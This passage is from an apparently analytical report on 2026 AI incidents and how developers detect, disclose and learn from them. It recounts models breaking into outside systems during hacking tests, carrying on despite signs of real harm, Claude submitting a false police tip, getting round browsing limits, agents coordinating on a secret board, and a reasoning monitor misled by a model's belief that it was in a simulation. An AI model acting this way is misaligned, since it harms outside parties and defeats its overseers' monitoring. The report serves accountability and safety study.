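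Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

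OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive had been wrong too. Fast disclosure probably makes such errors more common, and Anthropic showed some maturity by publishing the correction itself. But readers should treat any explanation a developer gives in the first week as provisional, especially when the developer blames a test environment rather than the model.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic took much longer to notice a failure outside its hacking tests. On 18 July it had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

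Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October. The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They called Anthropic's delay in telling them unacceptable.

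The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic considers all these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects, but it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

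| Incident in 2026 | Time until the developer noticed | How it noticed | Time from then until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | About seven months | It was gathering records for METR | Less than six weeks |
| Three more Claude models do the same, from April | Three to four months for the earliest | It searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Six days |
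| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About a week | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and an alert at OpenAI followed | One day |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip, 18 July | 72 days | It found the tip in its logs | 11 days |

In these four cases, the developer took far longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. Disclosure can also be slow, as when OpenAI said nothing about the German website for weeks. No developer caught any of these incidents while it was happening.

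Trends in detection times can mislead in both directions. A developer that searches its old records for the first time will find old incidents, so its average delay rises even though its detection has improved. Delays for recent months look too short because the incidents that take longest to detect have not been found yet. If half of all incidents come to light within a month and the rest after a year, then in December every known incident from November will have taken less than a month to find.

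Outsiders also found failures that developers had missed. In April an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and used them for unauthorised work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic stopped the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it, so it needs better monitoring much more than a faster response.

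### Who gets to investigate

METR got better terms in its second investigation than in its first. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to review one week of events. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended by mutual agreement, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. These terms are closer to what an INPO team gets, and they will make it harder for a rival lab to defend a six-day review.

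However, Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. Meta, which found a similar incident of its own, told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective when it had finished investigating. A company's own retrospective is useful, but it can't replace an outside one. METR also has less power than INPO over the companies it examines. INPO is backed by a regulator that can close a plant, and insurers take its grades into account. METR has to rely on customers, courts or politicians to act on its criticism.

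### Do lessons reach other labs?

Meta's case shows how one fault can affect several developers. In early August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test, broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Irregular, which had built the tests in which Anthropic's models went wrong, called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Within days, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked in a letter how Meta contained its models and who had authorised weaker safeguards during testing.

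When AI developers share a testing supplier, a single mistake in its tests can let every customer's models escape, but the supplier can also fix the fault once for everyone. In aviation, a regulator that learns of a faulty part can order every airline to replace it. No one has that power over AI testing firms, so other customers depend on the supplier's goodwill or on news coverage.

Anthropic has tried to fill part of this gap by contract. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Testers should normally cut the environment off from the internet and confirm that it is cut off before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision first, tell it exactly which systems it may attack, and watch its reasoning and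 actions as it works.

Developers should also confirm that the task has a solution. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion from its own incident. Forlini reported that 93% of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed on their secret message board came from the hardest 22%, some of which may have been impossible. The two rival labs published much the same lesson within a week of each other, and any developer can apply it easily.

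*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a company that advises security teams, quotes security expert Jessica Hebenstreit's complaint that OpenAI told defenders to learn from the attack without explaining what they should do. She thought OpenAI should have founded and paid for a public working group on best practices. OpenAI's account was still detailed enough to prompt Anthropic to search its own records.

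Known defences don't spread reliably either. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so the weaker developers didn't need a research breakthrough to meet it. Those results date from July, but a different tracker, described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), found large differences in December in how safely leading models behave as agents.

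The main private channel for such lessons is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it confidentially, which probably makes them more candid but prevents outsiders from judging the results. xAI, which has the weakest record in the major controversies this report covers, was not among the six. Anthropic attributed its July search to OpenAI's public post and didn't mention a private warning.

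Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising alerts about serious incidents. Davis-Besse's owners and United's pilots lacked a working alert system. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and promised outside testing only "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Responsible Care's record gives little reason to expect much from a declaration without inspections or penalties, though the Paris Call could become more useful if governments added them.

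In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a new US federal body, asked the official Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

### What OpenAI promised after July

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and promised many changes. Outsiders can verify only some of them.

| What OpenAI promised or announced | What outsiders can check |
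|---|---|
| Watch agents' reasoning and actions in research tests, and stop dangerous runs faster | Little, unless its embedded assessors report on it |
| Isolate its test environments from the internet | Little, though an escaped agent may leave traces on other people's websites |
| Pause some training while it improved security | Only the dates that OpenAI published |
| Disclose cases in which its models misbehave | Six reports in September |
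| Admit outside assessors | Four organisations began work in November |

OpenAI released the six reports with a voluntary set of rules for investigating and disclosing such cases, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It also introduced a new process for employees to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The new process is a sensible response to what went wrong in the spring, when a team saw agents misbehaving and the right people never heard about it.

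But a voluntary framework lets OpenAI decide what to disclose, whereas airlines don't choose which pilot reports NASA publishes. California alleges that OpenAI had made public only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents. The rest may have been trivial, but without regularly published totals, outsiders can't tell whether the published cases are typical or whether the number of incidents is rising.

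The promise of new monitoring is the most important one and among the hardest to check. OpenAI had failed to monitor its agents properly even after it caught them in control of a shared service on 5 July. Jake Williams, another expert quoted by IANS, called that failure "nothing short of negligence". If the new monitoring works, outsiders will mostly see nothing happen, and a quiet failure would look the same to them. The embedded assessors are therefore valuable mainly because they can see whether the monitoring works, provided that OpenAI lets them publish what they find.

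### Weaker pledges and longer pauses

Developers weakened their written promises in 2026, though they acted more cautiously in some ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The experts thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

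No company got more than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Their scores had barely changed from 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08 in the institute's December 2025 edition, and differences that small mean little when a handful of people award the grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. No company got more than a C− for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had told Fortune (2025) the previous winter that reviewers found the lack of such plans jarring.

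The institute campaigns for stricter regulation. The index mostly grades documents and policies, so a company can score well and still leave a test environment open to the internet. Anthropic came first in July, the same month it discovered its break-ins. But the reviewers were right to urge OpenAI to assess the risks of its internal models before using them widely inside the company. Days later, an internal prototype broke into Hugging Face.

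The index used evidence only up to 3 June, so it does not cover the reaction to the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused some training and delayed Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run and held back new models. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after July, and part of it was still on hold at the end of August.

Incidents don't explain all of this caution. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in early April because it had built Mythos, which it thought well-resourced attackers would want to steal. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. In April it also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated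 them only after repairs.

None of that prevented the break-ins. Anthropic admits that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company learned of this gap from the incidents, after months of deliberate work had failed to reveal it.

### More learning or more failures?

The number of known incidents can rise whether the actual number rises or falls. Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents in one year, and the public hears of the 10 that developers detect. If better safeguards cut the number of incidents to 50 the next year and better monitoring catches 40% of them, the public hears of 20. The public also hears of 20 if safeguards and monitoring stay the same but twice as many agents are in use, because they cause 200 incidents and developers still detect a tenth.

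There is some direct evidence that developers learn from incidents. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic may also have found part of the cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and the model would then break out of simulated test environments and attack other systems. None of the ordinary Claude models tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Better training environments should therefore make models less likely to attempt such actions, which more secure test environments can't do.

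The same figures also support the pessimistic view. A fall from 80% to 30% makes a harmful action about 2.7 times less likely in that scenario. If developers run more than 2.7 times as many agents in comparable situations, the number of harmful actions still rises. The simulation was an extreme case, so these percentages are weak evidence about everyday use, but growth on that scale is plausible. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and that faults had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

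Better models can also get past the checks meant to catch their misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the summer's break-ins, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had reasoned that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

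Fewer repeat incidents would be the most convincing evidence of progress, but it is too early to look for them. The break-ins with known dates by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all began before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, so they don't show whether the later fixes have worked. A few months without a reported break-in wouldn't show that either, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and about seven months to notice the January break-in. At that pace, a break-in from October could easily still be undiscovered in December. xAI has had longer to learn, but Grok failed publicly in May 2025, in July 2025 and again that winter with the undressed images.

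On present evidence, incidents make some developers safer, mainly against the kind of failure that has just embarrassed them or a close rival. The labs that suffered break-ins improved their hacking tests within weeks. But these improvements don't necessarily protect against other kinds of failure. Anthropic listed its new safeguards at the end of August, just over six weeks after the false tip, but had not yet noticed the tip in its logs.
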